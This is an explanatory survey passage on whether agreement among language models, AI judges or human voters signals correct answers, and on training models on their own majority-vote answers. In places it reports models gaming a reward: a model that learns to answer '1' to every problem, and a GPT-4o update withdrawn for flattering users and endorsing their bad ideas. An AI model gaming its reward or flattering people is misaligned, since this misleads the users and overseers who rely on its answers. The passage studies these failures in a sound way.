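Liu's *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among different models was a good way to choose between answers. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and Liu compared ways of picking one. Self-consistency picked the most common answer among the 12. Another method had Qwen score each of its own solutions from 0 to 10. For cross-model agreement, Qwen and three models from other developers (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved the problem once, without seeing the 12 solutions. The method then picked the solution whose answer matched the most of these four answers.

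| Questions | Self-consistency | Qwen's own scores | Cross-model agreement | At least one of the 12 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 (30 competition problems) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench (674 olympiad problems) | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems) | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
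| GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions) | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, cross-model agreement picked a correct solution to 17 problems, while self-consistency did so for 11. Qwen produced no correct solution to the other 13 of the 30 problems, so no selection method could have done better than 17.

Some of this gain probably came from consulting better models. When the four models answered AIME 2024 directly, their most common answer was right 70% of the time, and removing Qwen raised that to 77%. Liu therefore compared panels of different models with repeated samples from each of those models. The mixed panels were still 12 to 17 percentage points more accurate on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 and GPQA they ranged from 0.8 points less accurate to 3.6 points more accurate.

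Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They asked five models yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, future events and expert subjects, and sampled each model 25 times per question. The table compares the average accuracy of a single answer with that of a majority vote on two sets of questions.

| Model | Facts: single answer | Facts: majority | Expert subjects: single answer | Expert subjects: majority |
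|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 27.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 28.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 21.4% | 20.2% |

With only 100 factual questions and 35 expert ones, differences of a few points mean little. Pooling all five models' answers didn't help consistently. On forecasts of events that happened after the models' training, every method did about as well as a coin toss.

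The models did far worse on the expert questions than guessing, which would get half of them right. Low scores were to be expected, because the questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose creators rejected questions that leading models could already answer. The result still illustrates Condorcet's point that extra votes don't help when each voter is usually wrong.

The surprisingly popular rule did not make voting reliable. To apply it, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also asked each model what percentage of language models would say "yes". The models were better at predicting one another's answers than at finding the right ones. On the factual questions, the rule scored within about two points of a majority vote for every model. On the expert questions, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time.

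In one test, researchers showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. Shared knowledge can't explain this, because there were no correct answers. Nor can a shared preference for one letter, because the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for that. The models must therefore have been reacting to the strings in similar ways. However, the test doesn't show how often models make the same mistake on real questions.

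### Where wrong answers scatter and where they cluster

The way wrong answers are distributed can explain both findings. Suppose 100 models try a problem and 40 get it right. If the other 60 split evenly among 20 different wrong answers, the right answer gets 40 votes and each wrong answer gets 3. If 45 of the 60 give the same wrong answer, that answer wins by 45 votes to 40, even though the models are just as accurate as in the first case.

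The format of a question affects how often wrong answers match. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two models that make unrelated errors rarely give the same number. On a question with four options, two models that choose wrong options at random will match a third of the time, and on a yes-or-no question two wrong answers always match.

When a question has only two possible answers, every mistake adds a vote to the same wrong answer. In this respect yes-or-no questions are the least favourable setting for polling, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe them as the most favourable. Their results are strong evidence against polling on yes-or-no questions, but weaker evidence about problems with thousands of possible answers.

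*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) turns this idea into a threshold. If a model's wrong answers always split at least evenly between two alternatives, no wrong answer can get more than half of the votes, so any answer with more than half must be right. If they split at least evenly among three, more than a third is enough. If they all fall on one alternative, no level of agreement is enough. On questions where a wrong answer won the vote, the typical spread was equivalent to only 1.3 to 1.5 alternatives, which puts the threshold at about 67% to 75%. A developer can't measure the spread without knowing which answers are wrong.

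Errors can cluster even when there are many possible answers, because a tempting but mistaken method can lead every model to the same number. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also sampled models 200 times on each of 128 problems from two mathematics benchmarks, and looked at problems where the most frequent answer was wrong. On the easier benchmark, MATH, the leading wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong answers, depending on the model. On AIME it made up 20% to 63%. These figures exaggerate the clustering, because the most frequent answer is more likely to be wrong when errors cluster. Still, when several models erred on the same MATH problem, they converged on one wrong answer 53% of the time. Voting usually works on MATH because models rarely get the problems wrong, not because their mistakes scatter.

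### The shared-error floor

Agreement can't reveal a mistake that every model makes in the same way. Liu calls the share of questions where this happens the "shared-error floor" and gives a formula for it.

The formula assumes that questions differ in difficulty. On any one question, all the models have the same chance of being right, and that chance varies from question to question according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The models' errors are correlated because they find the same questions hard. A model that is wrong gives the most common mistake with probability s, and otherwise gives an answer that no other model gives. For M models with average accuracy a and error correlation ρ, the floor is:

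floor = s^M × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)]

where k = 1/ρ − 1.

Take four models with an accuracy of 0.7 and an error correlation of 0.4. Then k is 1.5 and (1 − a)k is 0.45, so the four fractions are:

- 0.45 / 1.5 = 0.30
- 1.45 / 2.5 = 0.58
- 2.45 / 3.5 = 0.70
- 3.45 / 4.5 = 0.77

Each fraction is the chance that one more model is wrong, given that all the models before it were. A single model is wrong 30% of the time. But if it is wrong, the question is probably hard, so the next model is wrong 58% of the time, and so on. Multiplying the fractions shows that all four are wrong on about 9.3% of questions. If their errors were independent, this would happen on 0.8%.

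The floor is 9.3% times s to the fourth power. The same method gives 45% as the share of questions that all four get right, which we can use to work out how far to trust a unanimous answer.

| Share of errors that fall on the common mistake | All four give the same wrong answer | Chance that a unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% | 98.7% |
| 90% | 6.1% | 88.0% |
| 100%, as on yes-or-no questions | 9.3% | 82.8% |

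The models' accuracy and error correlation are the same in every row, but the risk of a wrong unanimous answer varies more than tenfold depending on which wrong answers the models give.

Liu measured the floor on real questions with the same four models:

| Questions | All four give the same wrong answer | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0% | 100% |
| MATH-500 | 0.4% | 99.5% |
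| GPQA | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions on many subjects) | 14.3% | 70.2% |

A version of the formula that allows for several common mistakes predicted the floor to within about one percentage point on average across seven benchmarks. Like the effective number of votes, the floor requires some checked answers to calculate, but Liu estimates that a few hundred are enough.

The four models were unanimous on only about 26 of the 198 GPQA questions, and the answer key contradicted six of those answers, so the 3% floor amounts to nearly a quarter of the unanimous answers. Liu examined all six and found that two were right but in a format the grading software did not recognise. On another question, all four models gave an amount of energy per mole, while the key gave the same quantity per gram. Liu counts this as a shared error, though it could equally be a dispute about units.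 Other cases look more like real shared mistakes. For example, when asked how many revolutions a particle makes in an accelerator, all four models answered 2,500 instead of 3,536.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) also suggests that faulty answer keys inflate the apparent number of shared errors. It found 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 gave the same wrong answer. For six of those seven, either the key was wrong or more than one option was right. When nearly all the models agree on an answer that contradicts the key, there is good reason to check the key, as there was when Snow's crowdworkers outvoted an expert about the Egyptian president. On the other questions that all the models missed, their choices were often more divided.

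### Asking one model many times

Self-consistency is the easiest of the four practices to use because it requires only one model, but its answers are the least independent. In Liu's experiments, the errors of repeated samples from one model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.47 for models from different developers. On AIME 2024, accuracy levelled off after about eight samples. Even with 32 samples, Qwen was right only 43% of the time, while combining one answer from each of the four models gave the right answer 70% of the time.

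Ding found that GPT-4.1's answers to GPQA questions were wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its samples agreed. The data came from 53 people in a graduate computer science course, who drew 265,000 samples from three OpenAI models. GPT-4.1, the largest, reached that level of agreement on 77% of its entries. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached it on 62%, and was wrong in 36% of those. GPT-4.1 was no more accurate overall, so its higher agreement was misleading.

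Newer models are much more accurate, but Ding saw a similar pattern in a small check of 48 questions with Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an error rate of 20% at that level of agreement. Some of the errors may come from the benchmark, since a minority of GPQA questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled.

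Part of the agreement came from the position of the answer options rather than the science. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content before and after on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Both models also avoided option D, whatever it contained. A developer can run this check without an answer key, and an answer that changes when the options move doesn't deserve much trust.

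Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to investigate why GPT-4.1's samples agree on wrong answers. For each question, they estimated from other runs how often the model gave each wrong answer, then simulated independent samples with those frequencies. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME, and nearly all of the agreement for five other models. Most of the agreement on wrong answers therefore comes from the model giving one wrong answer to a question more often than the others. Drawing more samples identifies that answer more reliably, but doesn't make the model less likely to give it.

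As models improve, self-consistency has less to correct. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested it on the admission exam for American law schools. GPT-5 got 97.4% of 77 questions right, whether it used one sample or the majority of five. The leading models' few remaining errors were the same in all five samples. A small model, whose five samples were identical on only 22% of questions, improved from 51.9% to 55.8% with voting. But voting fixed ten of its answers and spoiled seven, so the gain could be luck.

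Agreement can still save money by showing a developer when to stop sampling. Ding calculated that stopping once one answer is clearly ahead takes 60% fewer samples, with no increase in errors. This works even when the leading answer is wrong, since the remaining samples wouldn't have changed the result.

### Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

A developer who wants more independent votes might use models from other companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models, found that errors were more alike among models from the same company and among accurate models. The second finding suggests that the most accurate models cast the least independent votes.

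Later studies confirm that mixing models from different developers helps, though usually only slightly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the effect in 15 models from nine developers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) measured it in 21 AI judges of product labels in online shops.

| Study | Task | Error correlation, same developer | Error correlation, different developers |
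|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Mathematics and science | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Chen | Easier mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | Product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |

At a correlation of 0.47, a panel of four models counts as only 1.7 effective votes under the standard formula. Yet a panel like that did much better than self-consistency on AIME 2024. The formula uses only whether each model is right or wrong, so it treats two different wrong answers as the same. It works well for yes-or-no questions but underestimates a panel whose wrong answers differ from one another.

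A stock market forecast has few possible answers and no proof to check. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared trading recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. A majority vote of the three was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model, whereas three independent models of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

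In another test, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used models' internal activity to estimate which claims they treat as true. Same-family pairs wrongly agreed on 9.8% of claims, and different-family pairs on 8.9%. With a different way of reading the activity, same-family pairs did slightly better. The study also describes a way to catch some shared errors without an answer key. If two models accept both a claim and its opposite, they must be wrong about one of them. But if they consistently accept a false claim and reject the true one, their answers look the same as agreement on the truth.

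Diversity can also lower accuracy if it means including weaker models. Chen formed all 455 trios from the 15 models. On the harder questions, a trio's majority vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. When Chen used only models of similar quality, three different models were about 2.7 points more accurate than three samples of the best one.

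Adding different models is therefore worthwhile if they are about as good as the best one available. A developer who already knows which model is best for the task may do just as well by using it alone. Liu accepts this when the models on a panel differ greatly in strength, but points out that people often don't know which model is best without an answer key.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

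Choosing among models' answers can't help when all of them are wrong. Chen therefore argues that developers should measure the share of questions on which every model fails. If that share is 5%, no vote or other method of selection can be right more than 95% of the time.

Chen's 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). The best single model answered 83.6% correctly, so picking a correct answer whenever any model gave one could have added about 11 points. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on the same five. These counts are small, and some of the mathematics problems may have faulty answer keys.

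Correlations between pairs of models can't reveal this share. Suppose models A, B and C answer two tests, each with four equally common types of question:

| Type of question | Models that are wrong on test 1 | Models that are wrong on test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | A, B and C | None |
| Type 2 | Only A | A and B |
| Type 3 | Only B | A and C |
| Type 4 | Only C | B and C |

On both tests, each model is wrong half the time and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, so the correlation between every pair is zero. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in test 1 and on none in test 2. For the 67 models, a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted that all of them would fail on about 2% of the mathematics problems, less than half the real figure. The calculation was accurate for pairs but became less accurate as Chen added models. Liu's formula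 also relies on pairwise correlation, so it is safer for a panel of four than for one of 67.

Question format also has a large effect. Chen found no multiple-choice GPQA question that all 52 models got wrong. When Chen removed the options and asked for a written answer, there were ten questions out of 79 that every model got wrong. With four options and 52 models, at least one model will probably pick the right letter by guessing. That doesn't help a majority vote, because the other models outvote it.

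A question that every model gets wrong isn't always dangerous, because the wrong answers may differ, and the developer can then tell from the disagreement that something is wrong. The shared-error floor counts only the questions on which all the models give the same wrong answer.

### Panels of AI judges

A judge reads an answer instead of producing one. It usually chooses between a few verdicts, such as "good" or "bad", so judges that are wrong will often agree with each other.

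Kohli asked nine models from seven developers to decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. As a panel, the nine models were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Their nine votes were worth 2.18 independent votes. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time.

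All nine judges gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 90.9% of those labels were right. When any judge disagreed, the panel was right only 63.1% of the time, so unanimity is useful evidence that a label is right. But the judges were unanimously wrong on 29 pairs, which would almost never have happened if judges of this quality were independent. On another 22 pairs, all nine were wrong but split between the two wrong labels.

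The study treats the majority vote of 100 people as the correct answer. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the panel's "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But this doesn't explain the whole result, because the judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also tested them on 1,000 pairs of AI answers for which the benchmark specified the better one. On those pairs, the panel was worth 1.99 votes and was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge.

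Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Removing one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, because its errors closely matched those of two other judges. More complex ways of counting the votes didn't help much. The Dawid–Skene method was slightly less accurate than a plain majority on the original sentence pairs, as one would expect when raters share errors.

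Other studies disagree about whether a panel is more accurate than its best member. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were worth only about 2.6 votes, but together they were more accurate than any one of them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median score from three or four judges was never clearly more accurate than the best judge's score. The study also examined 83 answers that an automated judge called Jev had confidently scored wrongly. The median score from three language models was the same wrong score on 82 of them.

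Panels of models are most reliable on tasks that most models already find easy, where a single model would often have been enough. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd for Ground Truth Approximation in Content Analysis* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) compared the majority labels of eleven models with existing human labels. The majority scored 0.987 out of 1 when sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 types, such as films and animals. The models had more trouble deciding why one scientific paper had cited another.

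These judges all worked separately, but models can also be shown one another's answers. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small language models changed their stated probability that a claim was true after being shown another model's view. In Pilgrim and Becker's model, people move to somewhere between their own view and other people's, but the language models sometimes moved beyond both. In simulations of 10,000 interacting models, based on these measurements, small shifts in one direction added up, and populations of four of the eight models came to give false claims a high probability of being true. Larger models may behave differently.

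Disagreement is still useful, because a split panel is a good reason to check an answer. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a later version of the paper by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, suggests using agreement to decide which questions need further checking, such as a search for evidence or a human review. Someone also has to check a random sample of the answers on which the panel agrees, to find out how often a unanimous panel is wrong.

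### People's votes on AI answers

On the website LMArena, people type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Voting is a sensible way to find out which tone or layout people like. It measures correctness only if voters can recognise a correct answer, and people who ask a question often don't know the answer.

Two events in April 2025 show that votes also respond to style and flattery. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation on LMArena, where it ranked second. The public version later ranked 32nd. That same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI said it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and that people who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. Neither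 event involved an answer key, so they don't show how often people prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

Collecting more votes doesn't correct for a preference that most voters share. Suppose a wrong answer is warmer and more confident than the right one. If 20% of voters check the facts and choose the right answer, and 65% of the others choose the warmer one, the wrong answer gets 52% of the votes. With ten voters, either answer could easily win, but with 10,000 the wrong answer almost always wins.

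LMArena estimates how much style features such as length and formatting influence votes, then adjusts the rankings to try to reduce that influence. The adjustment is imperfect because style and quality overlap. People may prefer a longer answer because it looks more impressive or because it explains more, and the votes alone don't show which.

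## Training a model on its own majority answer

Developers can also train a model on its own majority answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, called test-time reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for some of its outputs so that it produces more like them. "Test-time" means the developer trains the model on the same questions it has to answer, without an answer key.

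Each round has four steps:

1. Sample the model many times on one question. Zuo and colleagues drew 64 answers.
2. Take the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct although nobody has checked it.
3. Reward each answer according to whether it matches the pseudo-label.
4. Adjust the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

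The reward is:

reward = 1 if the answer equals the pseudo-label, and 0 otherwise

If 40 of the 64 answers match the pseudo-label, the average reward is 0.625. Each matching answer's reward is 0.375 above the average, and each of the others is 0.625 below it. If all 64 match, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. The next round samples answers from the adjusted model, so the pseudo-label can change.

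### The first results

Zuo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. The table shows how often a single answer was right. AMC is another American mathematics competition.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA | 29.1% | 27.7% |

Training on one test also improved scores on the others, so the model hadn't just memorised answers. But some of the gain probably came from shorter answers rather than better mathematics. Before training, a smaller version of the model solved only 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, a lower share than at the second-hardest level. It wrote about 2,300 tokens (word fragments) for each easy problem, not far below the limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71% of them with about 620 tokens each.

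Zuo and colleagues also noticed that rewards can be mostly right even when the pseudo-label is wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority vote was right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were the same as an answer key would have given. Because the wrong answers were scattered, most of them didn't match the wrong label and so correctly received no reward.

That 92% is less reassuring because most rewards can be correct even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose 10 of 64 answers give the leading wrong answer, 6 are right, and the other 48 give various other wrong answers. Those 48 correctly receive no reward, so 75% of the rewards are right. But the 10 wrong answers receive a reward and the 6 right ones don't, so training makes the leading mistake more common and the right answer rarer.

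### The tipping point

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the wrong one 70% of the time. A majority of nine samples is then wrong 90% of the time, and a majority of 64 is wrong 99.9% of the time. By Condorcet's theorem, when each sample is more likely to be wrong than right, drawing more samples makes the majority label more likely to be wrong.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the minimum risk. If the model is right with probability p, which is below 50%, and the developer draws m samples:

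chance of a wrong majority ≥ 1 − e^(−2m(0.5 − p)²)

With p = 0.3 and m = 64, this is 1 − e^(−5.12), or 99.4%, slightly below the exact figure.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two reasons a label can be wrong. The model's leading answer, the one it would give most often over unlimited samples, may be wrong. Or the leading answer may be right, but a small set of samples happens to favour another one. More samples fix only the second problem. When the leading answer is wrong, a small sample can still pick the right one by chance, as a vote of three samples would 22% of the time on this question. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers generally can't detect a wrong leading answer without outside information.

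With only two possible answers, the tipping point is 50%. With more, it can be lower, because the wrong answers may split the vote.

### Two questions over four rounds

In an invented example, a model answers two questions, each with two possible answers. It is initially right 60% of the time on question A and 30% of the time on question B. Suppose the vote always picks the model's leading answer, and each round of training doubles the odds in that answer's favour. On question A, the first round raises the odds of a right answer from 1.5:1 to 3:1, or 75%. The last column shows the average for a test with 60 questions like A and 40 like B.

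| Round | Right on question A | Right on question B | Test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 48% |
| 1 | 75% | 18% | 52% |
| 2 | 86% | 10% | 55% |
| 3 | 92% | 5% | 57% |
| 4 | 96% | 3% | 59% |

The average rises by 11 points while the right answer to question B almost disappears. After ten rounds, a batch of 64 samples would have only about a 3% chance of containing the right answer, so no method of choosing among the samples is likely to help.

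The majority was right on 60 of the 100 questions before training and is still right on the same 60. Training has made single answers almost as accurate as the original vote, but the model hasn't solved any of the questions that the vote got wrong.

Real training can do better than this, because what a model learns from one question can help it answer another. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, the smaller model's accuracy on AMC rose to more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote. But training a model on one question can also make its answers to another worse.

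### How often correct answers disappear

Averages can't show how many questions follow the path of question B. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) therefore trained three small models by majority vote and compared how often each model solved each problem early and late in training.

Across two mathematics tests, 21.6% of problems counted as "degraded" and only 0.7% as "learned". A problem was degraded if the model initially solved it at least half the time and its accuracy on that problem then fell by more than 20 percentage points. A problem was learned if accuracy rose from below 15% to at least 50%.

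These definitions make the comparison look worse than it is. A problem that went from 20% to 100% counts as "marginal stable", although this training often produces such large gains. The damage also varied between models. On MATH-500, Lin and colleagues report that 54% of problems degraded for Llama-3.2-3B, 14% for Qwen2.5-7B and less than 1% for Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of them. The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the model's average accuracy on the same test rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so the exact shares need confirmation.

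Most of the problems on which the model got worse probably began with a correct majority, since the model was right at least half the time. In the example with questions A and B, the model could only improve on such a problem. Lin and colleagues suggest that training on hard problems damaged the model's answers to easier ones.

On the MATH-500 problems that ended up degraded or were wrong throughout for Llama, the right answer won about 58% of the votes at the start of training but almost none in the final third. In between, there was a short period when the winner alternated between right and wrong answers.

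A developer can observe this period without an answer key by measuring the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. The flip rate peaks while answers compete, then falls as the model settles. It falls in the same way whether the model settles on the right or the wrong answer.

### Collapse to one answer for everything

In the examples so far, the model settles on a separate answer to each question, but with longer training on more questions, it can learn to give the same answer whatever the question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same majority reward on three collections of problems, then tested it on competition problems outside those collections.

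On two of the collections, the model did about as well as one trained with an answer key. The third, DAPO, contains about 17,400 harder problems. Accuracy on DAPO at first rose as fast as with an answer key, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed as the model's reward rose sharply. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer "1".

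A model can maximize this reward by giving the same answer every time. If every sample is "1", every sample matches the majority and earns the full reward. The workers in the candy game found the same strategy when they all claimed M&M's in every round.

The model didn't collapse when Shafayat and colleagues trained it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They think it quickly settled on one answer to each problem because there were so few. All its samples then earned the same reward, which left nothing to learn. The same effect may explain why Zuo and colleagues, who trained on tests with at most 500 problems, saw lasting gains.

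Two changes prevented collapse on DAPO for as long as the researchers trained the model. One was to take all the pseudo-labels from the original model and keep them fixed, so that the model couldn't create an easier target by changing its votes. Fixing the labels also keeps mistakes from compounding, but it doesn't correct labels that were wrong at the start. The other change was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, which a developer can select by the size of the majority. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes a related approach, combining different views of the data with a reward that doesn't come directly from the current model.

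### Recounting the same votes

Most later versions of the method still rely on how often each answer appears, according to *MS-TTRL* (2026). Several are designed to get more information from the samples than a plain count provides.

Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, base rewards on the full distribution of answers. Each answer's reward depends on its number of votes divided by the model's uncertainty when giving it. In their example, a wrong answer has seven votes and the right one has four. Plain voting gives the right answer no reward, while their formula gives it 0.24. They then add a bonus for less common answers that the model gives with low uncertainty, and drop answers with very little support. Across five tests, their method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 41.5% with plain voting to 44.2%.

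*CoRE*, by Mehrish and Vascon (2026), also considers how the model reached each answer. It links samples that give the same final answer, with stronger links if their written reasoning is similar and the model was confident. It then picks the group whose members support one another most. If n samples give the right answer and a larger group of m samples gives a wrong one, the right group wins without any help from confidence only if:

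similarity within right group / similarity within wrong group > (m − 1) / (n − 1)

With 8 right samples and 24 wrong ones, the threshold is 23/7, so the reasoning in the right group has to be about 3.3 times as similar as the reasoning in the wrong group. A difference in confidence between right and wrong samples can lower the threshold, and the difference that Mehrish and Vascon measured brought it below 1.

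The comparison covered 42 combinations of models and tests. CoRE improved on the untrained models by an average of 21.7 percentage points, and plain voting by 20.4, so plain voting achieved nearly all of the gain without CoRE's more elaborate count. CoRE's largest lead, 7.5 points, came from a model that scored 21.2% on GPQA with plain voting and 28.7% with CoRE. Random guessing on that test would score 25%.

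Lin and colleagues use the history of the votes instead. Their method reduces rewards while the majority answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to answers with a sizeable minority of the votes, and skips many updates on questions where a contested answer has become dominant. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 42.3% to 45.5%. Wang and colleagues make more cautious updates when a vote is close, which helps when the sampled answers are unlucky but not when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

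All these methods use information that a plain vote ignores, and they can recover an outvoted right answer if the model gives it more confidently or coherently than the wrong one. But all that information comes from the model that made the mistake. If the model confidently repeats one faulty approach, its wrong answers will look certain and their reasoning will look alike. These methods may then favour the wrong answer even more strongly than a plain vote would.

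### Bringing in new evidence

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) add a check that doesn't depend on the vote. A second model turns each solution into a short computer program, runs it, and compares the result with the solution's answer. In their best setting, a solution that passes counts as five votes and any other solution counts as one.

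Suppose again that 8 samples are right and 24 share a wrong answer. If 6 right samples and 1 wrong one pass the check, the right answer wins by 32 votes to 28. If 4 right samples and 2 wrong ones pass, it loses by 24 to 32. The result therefore depends on the quality of the check, and a small checking model can be quite unreliable. Liao and colleagues' main checking model classified only 73% of solutions correctly. Giving extra votes to solutions that passed worked better than ignoring those that failed. With an even weaker checking model, the labels were less stable than with plain voting.

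The program also follows the solution's own reasoning, so although it can catch an arithmetic error, it may repeat a misreading of the problem and confirm the wrong answer.

Even so, the method beat plain voting in all 15 comparisons on mathematics tests. Three of the papers report results for the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Each cell shows the model's score with plain voting, then with the alternative.

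| Method | New evidence? | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution of answers (Du and colleagues) | No | 15.8% → 19.8% | 47.3% → 50.2% | 73.0% → 73.6% |
| Similar reasoning and confidence (Mehrish and Vascon) | No | 20.0% → 18.9% | 47.3% → 48.9% | 71.7% → 77.0% |
| Running programs (Liao and colleagues) | Yes | 15.8% → 20.8% | 48.9% → 50.9% | 73.0% → 74.6% |

On these tests, adding new evidence has no clear advantage over counting the votes better. The differences are also small compared with the noise. The AIME score for plain voting alone ranges from 15.8% to 20.0% across papers, a spread about as large as the gains.

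The advantage of checking answers is much clearer on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Liao and colleagues used puzzles with two characters, which have only four possible answers, so mistakes can easily coincide. Before training, the model solved 52.1% of the puzzles. Training on the majority answer lowered this to 48.6%, while training with a logic program that checked the solutions raised it to 78.5%. A logic program can check these puzzles completely, but no comparable tool exists for most medical or political questions.

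A developer without such a tool can still obtain a few correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues found that an answer key for just 1% of the DAPO problems, or about 170, was enough to show when to stop training. Those answers reveal a collapse that the reward doesn't show, though they don't correct any pseudo-labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also argues for keeping some evidence independent of the training process, because several kinds of failure can stay hidden while the reward rises. The developer should also track each checked problem separately. On the test with questions like A and B, the average rose in every round, so it would never have given a reason to stop.

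## Testing the crowd proxy against facts that arrive later

Checked answers can show a developer when to stop training. If an organisation has already scored people or models by agreement, answers that arrive later can also show how good those scores were. But this comparison can easily make the proxy look better than it is.

### How to validate a proxy

The organisation should start with the decision the proxy will inform, because a score that identifies its weakest forecasters may not identify its best one. In the study by Himmelstein and colleagues, closeness to the crowd was better at separating weak forecasters from everyone else than at separating good forecasters from one another.

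The test then has to record the consensus and its date before anyone knows the truth. A prediction market's price keeps responding to news until the question resolves, so the closing price is often close to the answer. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which compares language models with traders on the prediction market Manifold, treats the closing price as an upper limit on what a human crowd can achieve. For a fairer comparison, it uses the last price before each model's training data ended. If nobody had bet by then, it uses the market's opening probability, which the market's creator sets and which is 50% by default. That number isn't a crowd's opinion, so the record should also show how many people contributed.

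The organisation should also note who could see the consensus. Metaculus concedes in *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores* that anyone who always copies its community prediction will get a high accuracy score. The site hides that prediction for a while on each question, which partly limits copying.

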